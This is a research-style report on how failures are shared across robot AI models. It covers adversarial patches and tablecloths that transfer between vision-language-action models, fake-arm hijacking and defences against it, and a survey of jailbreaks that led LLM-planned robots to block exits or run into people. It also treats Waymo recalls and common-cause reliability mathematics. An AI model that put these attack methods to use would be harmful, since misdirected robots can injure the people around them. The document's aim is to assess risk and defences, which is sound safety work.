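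### Descendants of OpenVLA fail, and π0 mostly doesn't

The clearest evidence about lineage comes from a patch attack that Lu and colleagues published in November 2025. They designed patches on OpenVLA and tried them on three kinds of model: a descendant fine-tuned on all four LIBERO task sets together, four descendants each fine-tuned on one task set, and Physical Intelligence's π0, which has a different backbone, training data and action head. The table shows average success rates over 400 simulated attempts.

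| Model attacked | No patch | Patch from OpenVLA trained in simulation | Patch from OpenVLA trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly fine-tuned descendant | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| Separately fine-tuned descendants | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The last column, which the paper labels "physical", reports results from the simulator. The researchers designed the patch in that column on a model trained on real robot recordings. They also tried a patch on a real arm, and the arm failed all three tasks in each of three runs. This suggests that the attack can work on real hardware, but nine runs is a small sample.

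The 43.5% average combines very different results across task sets. The descendant fine-tuned separately on the long, multi-step tasks succeeded in 3% of attempts, while the other three succeeded in 43% to 66% of attempts on their own tasks. The patch came from a version of OpenVLA that had also trained on the long tasks, so the most affected descendant shared both its ancestor and its task data with that model. This might also help explain why the jointly fine-tuned descendant did so badly, since its training included the long tasks too.

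Simply having a patch in view may account for part of π0's six-point drop. Random noise alone lowered the original OpenVLA's score by about five points, and the π0 results include no random patch for comparison. Older attack methods left π0 between 88.5% and 92%, so the new patch was at most slightly more effective.

### Why related models react alike

Lu and colleagues explain transfer by the linear map they found between two models' visual features. If one model's features are roughly a stretched and rotated copy of the other's, then a patch that pushes the first model's features a long way will usually push the second's as well. They turn this into a lower bound:

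change in the second model ≥ σ × (change in the first model) − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map scales a change in any direction, and ε limits how much the part outside the map can shift. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 1, a patch that moves the first model's features by 10 units must move the second's by at least 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units. An attacker can therefore design the patch using only the first model and still expect it to affect the second.

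The bound guarantees almost nothing when σ is close to zero. This can happen because a map between two large sets of features often flattens some directions almost completely. The map also leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so ε could be large. Even a big change in features may not cause a wrong movement, because it may not affect later parts of the model. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the linear fit for many pairs of models and checking whether better-fitting pairs share more attacks.

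Other work suggests that whether an attack transfers depends mostly on the vision encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) paired one language model with different encoders, and attacks transferred well between encoders of the same group but poorly between groups. One possible reason is that different encoders give weight to different regions of the same picture, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found, so a change that affects one encoder may not affect another. But a related encoder isn't enough for transfer. OpenVLA and π0 both use SigLIP, yet Lu and colleagues' patch had little effect on π0.

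The same pattern appears in AI agents that operate web browsers. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), images altered to attack one model were tested on a second. They made the agent choose what the attacker wanted in 81% to 94% of cases when the second model was a newer version or close variant of the first, and in 4.5% to 23.8% of cases when the two models came from different families.

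### From a base model to its descendants

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested a realistic case in which the attacker has only the public base model. Their method, EDPA, is "model-agnostic" in that it can be applied to many models, but in the main experiments they designed a separate patch for each one. In an appendix, they designed patches on base models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO task sets, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with an improved recipe.

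| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25% | 3% | 15% |
| Random noise | 47% | 14% | 19% |
| Patch from the base model | 75% | 30% | 24% |
| Patch from the fine-tuned model itself | 100% | 65% | 46% |

Patches from the base model raised failures by 49.8, 27.0 and 9.3 percentage points. Random noise also produced about half of the rise for π0 and over 40% of it for the other two. Sharing a base model therefore helped the attacker, but much less against π0 than against OpenVLA, even though the π0 patch came from π0's own base model. Xu and colleagues suspect that π0 holds up better because its training included wrist-camera images from the start. Fine-tuning also seems to have removed some of the inherited weakness, since attacks developed directly against the fine-tuned models worked much better.

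### The phantom arm

Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches tended to look like robot arms, although they had not designed them to. They suggest that vision encoders learn the arm's appearance too thoroughly because it fills a large part of almost every training image. The arm is this prominent even across robot datasets that differ in many other ways.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the observation in an attack. Its patch weakens the model's features for the real arm and supplies false ones, so the model locates its arm at the patch and plans movements from the wrong starting point. If B's gripper is already beside a glass but the model locates it half a metre to the left, the robot may swing right to reach the glass and knock it off the counter.

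The patch, designed using one OpenVLA model, caused an average failure rate of 61.64% on 11 other models, compared with 37.53% for the best earlier method. A patch designed using real recordings averaged 63.68% on 12 models in the simulator. Results varied widely between models. With the first patch, other versions of OpenVLA failed almost every time, while UniVLA's failure rate rose from 5% to 74% and CronusVLA's only from 8% to 21%. The three models represent movements differently but may have related encoders, so the strong effect on UniVLA doesn't necessarily show that the patch works on unrelated models.

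A false arm can work even without this kind of design. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) added a natural-looking second robot arm to the simulated scene. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's fell from 92% to 45%. The models are probably vulnerable because their training data usually shows only one arm. If a real second arm has the same effect, robots from A and B could disrupt each other by working at the same counter, even without an attacker.

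### Patterns that cross between families

Newer attacks suggest that having a model from a different family than the attacker's protects a maker less than Lu and colleagues' results could imply. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed two versions of a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, and used them unchanged on four other models. The table shows average success rates in simulation.

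| Model attacked | No patch | Random patch | Designed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for the design) | 96% | 62% | 33–35% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37–42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39–41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49–50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24–26% |

π0 did worse than the model on which the researchers had designed the patch. They also repeated Lu and colleagues' method with FastWAM as the starting model, and π0's success fell to 49%, far below the 86% in the original study. So the earlier result reflected a particular attack and set-up, and π0 has no general immunity to patches from other families. The patch's position also makes a big difference. At three other places on the table, the same designed patches left the five models with success rates between 50% and 91%. The researchers report that printed versions also disrupted a real robot.

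Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a patterned tablecloth in *RefCloth*. They designed the pattern on OpenVLA-OFT and tested it in simulation on two Physical Intelligence models. With a plain cloth, π0 succeeded in 75.75% of attempts and π0.5 in 92.75%. With the designed cloth, the rates fell to 13.25% and 49%. With random patterns of similar strength, they were 56% and 86%, so most of the drop came from the design. In one test, π0.5 put the milk in the basket instead of the ketchup.

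All three models in the tablecloth study use encoders from the SigLIP family, which might account for some of the transfer, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared encoders from other causes. A tablecloth also covers much more of the camera's view than a small patch, which gives the attacker a larger area to alter, though someone may well notice a strange new tablecloth.

### Causing failure is easier than choosing the action

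Most of these attacks only make the robot fail. Attacks that make it do something specific appear to transfer less well. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes patches meant to send the robot to an object of the attacker's choice. When the researchers moved patches between variants of one model, InstructVLA, the best method succeeded in only 8% to 12% of cases. A robot has to make many movements in a row to pick up the wrong object, and an error in any of them can make the attack fail.

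On a real robot arm, the same method made StarVLA's GR00T policy pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. The researchers had fitted the patch to that policy's behaviour, so the trials show that the method can steer a physical robot, but not whether one patch could steer robots from two makers.

### Checking the camera against the joints

Sensors in the robot's joints offer a possible defence against the phantom arm, because they directly measure where the real arm is even when a patch changes where the model sees it. Wang and colleagues combine the sensor readings with the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. They then find which parts of the image produce robot-like features in the vision encoder. If the two locations are far apart, the system raises an alarm and hides the suspicious regions from the encoder.

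They measured detection as the chance that an attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the task sets, detection ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 for eight attacks on OpenVLA and from 0.950 to 0.998 for four attacks on π0. The defence also restored much of the robots' performance. Under the VLA-Hijack attack, it raised π0's average success rate from 21% to 89%. Under Lu and colleagues' attack, it raised OpenVLA's from 0% to 63%, compared with 68% when there was no patch. The defence barely changed average performance on clean scenes.

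In a test where a real robot arm had to put a yellow duck in a bowl, a patch cut successes from 19 to 5 in 20 trials. With the defence on, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and the robot succeeded in 16. Changes in lighting and background in simulation also caused little trouble.

An attacker who knows about the defence can design a patch to avoid it. In Wang and colleagues' test of this, patches that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise, but the test covered only one type of attack on one model and task set. The method also checks only the robot's perception of itself, which is a larger gap. A pattern that makes the robot confuse milk with ketchup, without disturbing its view of the arm, could escape detection. Wang and colleagues did not test the defence against the tablecloth or the patch designed on FastWAM. To use the defence, each maker would also have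 to supply its robot's geometry and keep its cameras calibrated.

### Reusing one model's defence on another

The other defence makes use of the models' shared origin. One way to protect a model is to train its vision encoder on images that contain patches, so that it learns to produce the same features with and without them. Xu and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and cut its average failure rate under their own attack from 100% to 66%. The training takes a lot of work if every maker must repeat it for every task.

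Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, asked whether a model trained for one task could borrow the protection of a model trained for another. They subtract an encoder's weights before the protective training from its weights afterwards, then add the difference to the second model:

protected encoder = second model's encoder + (hardened encoder − original encoder)

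The differences from two tasks partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged them, so they scaled the average back up to the typical size of a single difference. On one set of tasks, patches on both cameras had cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 22.2%, and the borrowed defence raised it to 95.4%. On the long tasks, the defence raised the success rate from 10% to 79.4%. New patches designed against the protected models lowered the rates to 81.2% on the first set and 46.6% on the long tasks.

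The researchers also tested π0 on a real arm, running each of four tasks 100 times under each condition. Printed patches reduced its average success rate from 68% to 20.3%. The borrowed defence raised it to 45.8%, so the robot still failed more than half the time. Training separately for each task achieved only slightly more, 48.5%, and took much more work.

Protection against one attack may not work against another. With differences learned from EDPA patches, OpenVLA had success rates of 2% and 0.8% under a different attack, which interferes with the model's attention. Broader protective training raised these rates to 71.8% and 43.2%, and the protection remained broad when borrowed. Protection sometimes also reduced success in normal use. With no patch present, π0's success rate on the long tasks fell from 81% to 75.8%.

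The addition works only between models with the same backbone and matching weights. For such models, a supplier could in principle do the protective training once and send the difference to A and B to add to their own fine-tuned encoders. However, the experiments tested transfer between tasks, and A's and B's encoders may differ from each other more than those in the study did.

### Jailbreaks of robots that take spoken or written orders

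Some robots use a language model to interpret instructions and plan what to do. A jailbreak is wording that gets such a model to ignore its safety rules. In 2024, Robey and colleagues induced harmful behaviour in three systems with a 100% success rate, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The systems were a language model for self-driving, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and Unitree's Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5. The harmful actions included blocking emergency exits and deliberately running into people. Another 2024 project, BadRobot, achieved jailbreaks by voice.

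These results show that several robots were vulnerable, but not that one text works on all of them. Jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) found lower success rates on robot-like agents. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that the resulting plans often contain logical errors or call functions that the robot doesn't have. A text that defeats the safety rules of both A's and B's planners might therefore produce a workable plan for only one of the robots.

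The best direct evidence about transfer comes from models without a robot attached. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attacked 16 vision-language models and found text jailbreaks that transferred between them, with some sign that they transferred better when the language model was the same. Image jailbreaks did not transfer between models of this kind. The shared component that matters most may therefore be the language model for text attacks, whereas for patches it seems to be the vision encoder.

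Robots that share only a planner, such as Google DeepMind's ER 2, might therefore respond differently to a patch but still accept the same harmful instruction. A filter that looks for dangerous wording would catch some of these instructions, but *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an attack whose individual instructions look harmless but still lead to a hazardous result.

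## Do different bodies and workplaces keep failures apart?

Robots with different bodies are less likely to share some errors, mainly those in grasping and movement. Different bodies do much less to stop robots from misreading the same object or making the same bad plan. Robots in different workplaces tend to fail at different times, but a software error remains in all of them, and one event, such as a power cut, can still expose a weakness in many machines on the same day.

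### The case for independence

A model error hurts someone only if several other things also go wrong. Suppose A's robot fails to grasp a glass because the checkpoint it shares with B's robot misjudges distances on patterned trays. For B's robot to fail the same day, the hotel must also use patterned trays, B's camera must view them from an angle that produces the error, and B's hand must be too narrow to compensate for being a few centimetres off. If each of these conditions held half the time, independently of the others, B's robot would fail in one case out of eight. Even then, it might hurt no one, because it was moving slowly enough to stop on contact or because the glass was plastic.

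Random variation in the hardware also makes failures less likely to coincide. On the cheap arm that Yu and Qiu tested, small errors from the motors and joints add up over a long task, so two of these arms running the same model weights on the same tray could fail on different attempts.

The weak point is the assumption that the conditions are independent. For example, two makers who follow the same supplier's instructions may mount their cameras in similar places.

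### Does a different camera position help?

If one maker's robot views a scene from above and another's views it from the side, one might fail where the other succeeds, because robot models can be very sensitive to camera position. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), modest changes to simulated tasks cut performance from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position were among the most damaging. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) found a smaller effect, also in simulation. The average success rate of π0.5 fell by 16 percentage points when four cameras were moved to positions that were not in the training data.

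However, this sensitivity makes the robots' errors differ partly by adding new ones. If B mounts its camera at an unusual angle, its robot may fail in scenes that A's handles well, and still fail on the patterned tray.

Developers are also reducing this sensitivity. *VersaCamVLA* introduces a model that makers can configure for different cameras, and that model lost only 0.81 points in the same test. If makers adopt such models, their robots should fail less often, but the remaining failures will probably depend less on the camera and so be more alike.

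*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a model trained to choose consistent movements from different viewpoints, then tested on a real robot with cameras in new positions. The model succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. With a headphone stand it succeeded in only 14 of 30, compared with 5 for a model that had only been trained on several views. The remaining difficulties included thin objects, poor visibility and ambiguous depth. Thinness is a property of the object, so another maker's robot would probably have trouble with it too.

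### One model on several arms

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) provides the strongest sign that errors carry over from one robot body to another. The researchers trained a model on a six-jointed UR3 arm, then ran it on a seven-jointed Flexiv arm in the same scenes. Average success was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv. Success on the UR3 ranged from 37% to 80% across the six tasks, but the two arms never differed by more than about 3 points on any task. The percentages fit 30 attempts per task, which would mean the arms were never more than one success apart. The same tasks were hard for both arms, though they might also be hard for an unrelated model.

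*One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) found nearly the opposite in simulation. It replaced a pair of ALOHA arms with ARX arms, kept the scenes and cameras fixed, and started the hands in the same positions. Success fell from about 89% to 35%. If both robots met the same mix of scenes, the ALOHA arms must have succeeded and the ARX arms failed in at least 54% of all scenes. This is a large difference between bodies, but it consists of extra failures by the ARX arms, which may also have failed in every scene where the ALOHA arms did.

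A failed grasp on a new body may begin as an error of perception, partly because the camera usually sees the robot's own hand. *Cloak* (2026) hides the hand from the model and finds that this helps a model move to a new body more than improving the format of the movement commands does. A comparison model without the masking aimed badly with an unfamiliar gripper and never lined up to grasp a towel.

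The format of the commands can also matter. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) moved several models from a simulated UR5 arm to a Fanuc arm, while also shifting the base and rotating the hand's coordinates. Without further training, the researchers' own format worked and all the others failed completely. After training on 50 demonstrations on the Fanuc, models that specified the position of the hand roughly recovered, while those that specified joint angles did worst.

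Models often score near zero on a new robot body they haven't been adapted to. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), general-purpose VLAs and world action models almost never succeeded on five unfamiliar simulated arms. *LAP* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, MolmoAct and the base version of π0.5 failed to produce meaningful movements on any of the robots tested. Robots that fail at everything also fail together, so these results aren't evidence that failures are independent. Such results are why makers fine-tune the models before selling their robots.

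Models designed for several bodies do much better. The model in *Supply Geometry* receives the positions of objects relative to the hand, with no joint readings, and it succeeded in 71% to 87% of attempts on the same five arms. *GOTT* (2026) tested one grasping checkpoint on three real combinations of arm and hand, with success rates of 90%, 90% and 96% over 50 attempts each. Both 90% results came from the Franka arm, mainly because it had less room to reach, so the difference was mostly due to the body.

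### Gemini Robotics 2 on three set-ups

Google DeepMind ran the same checkpoint of Gemini Robotics 2 on Apptronik's Apollo 2 with two kinds of hand, and on a pair of Franka arms with simple grippers. The success rates below come from the company's charts, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Robot and hand | Success by task |
|---|---|
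| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf 76.3%, from a table 68.4%, from the floor 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a bulb 92%, tying a rubbish bag 44%, ziplock bag 40%, screwing in a bulb 36%, dustpan 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | Precise insertion 89.6%, assembling kits 78.9%, general picking and placing 74.2% |

humanoid.guide sees a widening gap between reliable grippers and fragile five-fingered hands. The figures can't establish that, because each set-up had different tasks. They do show that results vary a great deal on a single body. With the SharpaWave hands, success differed by 56 points between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in.

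The smaller On-Device 2 allows a slightly better comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that after adaptation the model succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on the SO101 arm and 75.6% on a Dexmate robot, up from 6.7% and 33.3% with the previous version. The new model raised each robot's success rate by more than 40 points, while the difference between the two robots with the new model was 22 points. Since a supplier's improvement carried over to two very different bodies, a supplier's mistake presumably could too.

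Movements learned on one robot can also transfer to another. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on Apollo and the Franka arms that it had been taught only on the ALOHA 2 robot, and vice versa. A faulty movement learned from one maker's data might spread the same way.

Each maker still has some protection of its own. Google DeepMind recommends combining On-Device 2 with separate controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and limiting force, plus safety functions designed for the particular hardware. Because these depend on the robot's body, they may catch an error on one maker's robot but miss it on another's. But a force limit that keeps a robot from crushing a glass won't stop it from filling the glass with cleaning fluid that the model has mistaken for water.

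A different body does not correct a bad plan either. *LIBERO-Plus* found that models tended to ignore their instructions completely, and giving the robot a different hand would not fix that. Google DeepMind's planner, ER 2, can direct quite different machines. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google showed it steering Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot and dividing a task between a wheeled robot and a humanoid. If ER 2 mistakenly inferred that a patient had finished with a tray, any of these robots might take it away.

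### The same mistake in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, ran the same driving system in several cities, in cars with similar bodies. Location was one of the main things that varied, so Waymo is a good test of whether operating in different places makes failures less correlated.

Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that its cars sometimes set off again after stopping, or while stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had designed the system not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what others would do, it began to classify the car as blocking the bus, so the car moved when it should have waited. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the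 defect.

Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, which are hundreds of miles apart. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped on 22 September, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator's defects office to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). These counts don't establish that every incident had the same cause. Still, different streets did not prevent the mistake, because stopped school buses triggered it and both cities have them.

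Location did spread the failures out. All the cars had the weakness, but a car failed only when it met a school bus in certain circumstances. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, about one every four days, and no collisions, from a fleet that drove around two million miles a week. Because few failures coincided, Waymo had time to react. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a correction throughout the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

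The correction may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. At least one later incident had another cause, which shows that similar incidents can have separate causes even within one fleet. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

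Robots from different makers have more varied bodies than Waymo's cars, so they should share fewer errors. But their workplaces have a lot in common. Robots will encounter glasses, doors and people's hands in different buildings, just as Waymo's cars encounter school buses on different roads.

### What can make many robots fail at once?

A software update can give a whole fleet a new weakness within weeks. Waymo's school-bus error first appeared with the August release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Gradual updates help only if someone notices the error before the update reaches every machine. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them together, whereas makers A and B may install a supplier's new checkpoint months apart. That delay would separate their failures at first, but whichever maker updated later would also keep the old error for longer.

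Bad weather can put many machines in the same difficult situation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system, so the newer generation still had the weakness. The report describes only one such event, but a storm over a whole city could have produced several.

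The best-documented coincident failure followed a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city. Waymo's system treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a person a confirmation request. Waymo (2025), in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting too long for an answer. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

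Asking for help is sensible for one car but fails when hundreds ask at once, because they all depend on the same staff. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Robots that stop and call for help when unsure could cause the same problem in a hospital corridor, even if every model error involved were harmless.

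An ordinary product redesign could have a similar effect without any emergency. Suppose a drinks company replaced its labelled bottles with clear, unlabelled ones and delivered them to hospitals, hotels and shops in the same week. Robots of every brand that had relied on the label would encounter the new bottles within days.

An attacker can choose the time and place. The evidence comes from experiments, such as one in which a patch designed on FastWAM also misled π0 in simulation. Different robot bodies would make the results less predictable, but an attacker who wants disruption may not care whether a robot drops a glass or fails to grasp it.

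### Which errors stay apart?

The table gives a rough judgement for robots that share a model. The row about balance is the least certain because the comparisons between robot bodies mostly tested arms and hands.

| Error | Separated by different bodies? | Separated by different workplaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable grasp or limited reach | Often | Partly, if the objects differ |
| Loss of balance | Probably | Partly, if the floors differ |
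| Misjudged distance | Partly, through cameras and hand size | Only if the scenes that cause it are local |
| Object mistaken for another | Rarely | Only if the object is uncommon |
| Ignored instruction or bad plan | Rarely | Only if the tasks differ |
| Waiting for an overloaded help service | No, if the robots share the service | No, if the robots share the service |

Robots with different bodies can make the same error but cause different amounts of harm. If a light tabletop arm and a full-size humanoid both mistake a person's hand for a cup, the humanoid will probably do more damage. Mixing the two in one building would not stop them from making the mistake together, but fewer of the mistakes would be serious than if every robot were a humanoid.

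## How does a shared cause change the worst case?

A shared cause can make a day with a thousand robot accidents far more likely without raising the average number of accidents. Splitting the same robots among several independent models makes the bad days less severe but more frequent. Reliability engineers worked out most of the mathematics for nuclear plants and flight software, and it applies fairly well to robots, but the typical values used with it do not.

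### The beta factor

Engineers who add a backup to a safety system need to know how often the backup will fail along with the original. The usual starting point is the beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear safety and goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. It divides a unit's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to causes that hit every unit at once:

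λ = λ(independent) + λ(common)

β = λ(common) / λ

So β is the share of a unit's failures that come from common causes. Take two robots that each fail once in 100 tries, where either could do the job alone. If β is 10%, then

P(both fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

This is about once in 900 tries, compared with once in 10,000 if the robots failed independently. Even if only 1% of failures had a shared cause (β = 1%), the rate would be roughly double the independent one, because a backup gives no protection against those failures.

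IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing β. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the resulting values as 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. A draft of the standard (IEC, 1997) gave credit for using sensors from different manufacturers, but only if they were "not re-badged". Two brands of humanoid robot that run the same checkpoint have something close to re-badged software.

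We can't apply these values directly to robot models. The draft's tables are based on engineering judgement because the drafters knew of no data to calibrate them. The tables also cover only hardware, because the drafters did not think it feasible to model software failures. The IEC kept this restriction in the second edition, where the annex title refers to "hardware-related" common cause failures. The annex therefore does not cover an error in a model's weights.

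The usual values for common-cause failures may be too low even for hardware. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. The installations also differed a lot, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

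No one seems to have measured β for robot models. Benchmark results are a poor substitute because two models' failures overlap partly by chance, and the amount of overlap also depends on how many very hard tasks the researchers chose. A proper estimate would need records of failures in ordinary use, with enough detail to identify their causes.

### Shocks that hit some machines and miss others

In the beta-factor model, a common cause hits either one unit or all of them. That is a bad fit for robots, because a patterned tray can only mislead the robots that meet one. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, developed a more flexible model based on shocks that arrive at random. For two machines there are three independent streams of shocks: one hits only the first machine, one hits only the second, and one hits both. If the streams have rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂,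 the probability that the first machine survives beyond time s and the second beyond time t is

P = exp[ −λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ · max(s, t) ]

The last term uses the later of the two times because a shared shock before then would stop at least one machine too early. In one of their examples, a jet engine explodes and destroys the engine next to it. The formula keeps the same form, with adjusted rates, if a shared shock can also disable only one machine or neither.

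Suppose two robots each break down once in 1,000 days on average, and a tenth of each robot's breakdowns come from shocks that disable both. Over 100 days, the chance that both break down is 1.7%, compared with 0.9% if they were independent. But the chance that neither breaks down also rises, from 81.9% to 82.7%. Marshall and Olkin show that the two probabilities rise by the same amount if each machine's overall failure rate stays fixed. A hospital that needs both robots to serve dinner does slightly better with shared shocks. If it needs only one and keeps the other as a backup, it is almost twice as likely to have no working robot.

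The full model becomes unmanageable for a fleet because it needs a separate rate for every possible group of machines, and ten robots form 1,023 groups. The engineer W. E. Vesely proposed a simpler version, which *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* develops further. In this version, each unit has its own constant failure rate, shared shocks arrive at a constant rate, and every unit has the same probability of failing in each shock.

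### One model or four for 100,000 robots

A model of this kind is enough to compare fleets. Imagine 100,000 robots, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of making a harmful error, meaning one that hurts someone or breaks something. On average there is one such error a day. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten or more on the same day is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … + 1/9!) ≈ 1 in 9 million

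A day like that would come about once in 25,000 years.

Suppose now that 10% of each robot's risk comes from a shared condition, such as a new type of packaging that the model misreads. The condition arises on 1 day in 10,000 and causes a harmful error in 1% of the robots. This adds 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million, to each robot's daily risk, and we reduce the independent risk by the same amount. The average is still one error a day, but about once every 27 years, around 1,000 robots make a harmful error on the same day.

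If the robots are divided equally among four independent models, each with its own equally rare condition, a shock hits only about 250 robots. But any of the four conditions can cause a shock, so shocks come about every 7 years. Shocks would hit two models on the same day only about once in 46,000 years.

The table adds two other ways in which the shared 10% could arrive. The average is one error a day in every row.

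| Arrangement | Robots failing in one shock | Average time between shocks | Chance of a shock within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, every robot hit | 100,000 | 2,700 years | 0.4% |
| One model, 1% of robots hit | 1,000 | 27 years | 31% |
| Four models, 1% of one model's robots hit | 250 | 7 years | 77% |
| One model, 0.01% of robots hit | 10 | 100 days | Almost 100% |

β is 10% in all four rows, so even a good measurement of β would not tell us how bad the worst day could be. We would also need to know what fraction of the robots a typical shock hits, and this may often be small. Waymo's school-bus defect was in every recalled car, but the citations known to the company work out at roughly one car in 13,000 on any given day. A software update, a storm or an attacker could hit a much larger share.

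In this example, the fleet makes about 10,000 harmful errors over 10,000 days under every arrangement, so using four models doesn't prevent any. About 1,000 of those errors come from shocks. The quality of the models therefore matters a great deal. If the four models were on average 10% more error-prone than the single one, they would cause 1,000 extra errors over the same period, as many as the large shock that using four models was meant to break up.

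The assumption most likely to fail is that the four models have unrelated weaknesses. If half of the shared risk came from conditions that all four handle badly, all 1,000 robots would still sometimes fail on the same day. This would happen every 55 years, less often than with a single model, and smaller shocks of 250 robots would come every 14 years. Unequal market shares would also weaken the protection, because a shock to a model that ran 70% of the robots would hit 700 of them.

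The example also assumes that the risk stays constant, but a new checkpoint can bring new errors that are most common before anyone notices them. And it assumes that each condition lasts one day. If a condition lasted five days and nobody stopped the robots, the total could approach 5,000.

Stopping quickly may help as much as using different models. The IEC draft includes worked examples for pairs of electronic units, with values of β for the failures that automatic tests can detect. Two similar units with poor testing have a β of 5%. Using different technologies lowers this to 2%, and good testing alone lowers it to 1%. Doing both lowers it to 0.5%. The lower values for testing apply only if the system can reach a safe state before the second unit fails. A similar benefit for robots would require maker A to report an error and maker B to act on the report before B's robots met the same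 condition.

### Why separately built models still fail together

Four models would probably have related weaknesses even if their developers shared nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by separate teams will generally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Their argument applies equally well to robot models.

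Let θ be the difficulty of a situation, defined as the proportion of all the models developers might have built that would fail in it. Pick two of those models at random. In any one situation, each fails with probability θ, and one failure has no influence on the other, so both fail with probability θ². A robot meets many different situations, so we take the average over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

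The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all situations are equally hard. Otherwise, one model's failure is evidence that the situation is hard, so the other model is more likely to fail too.

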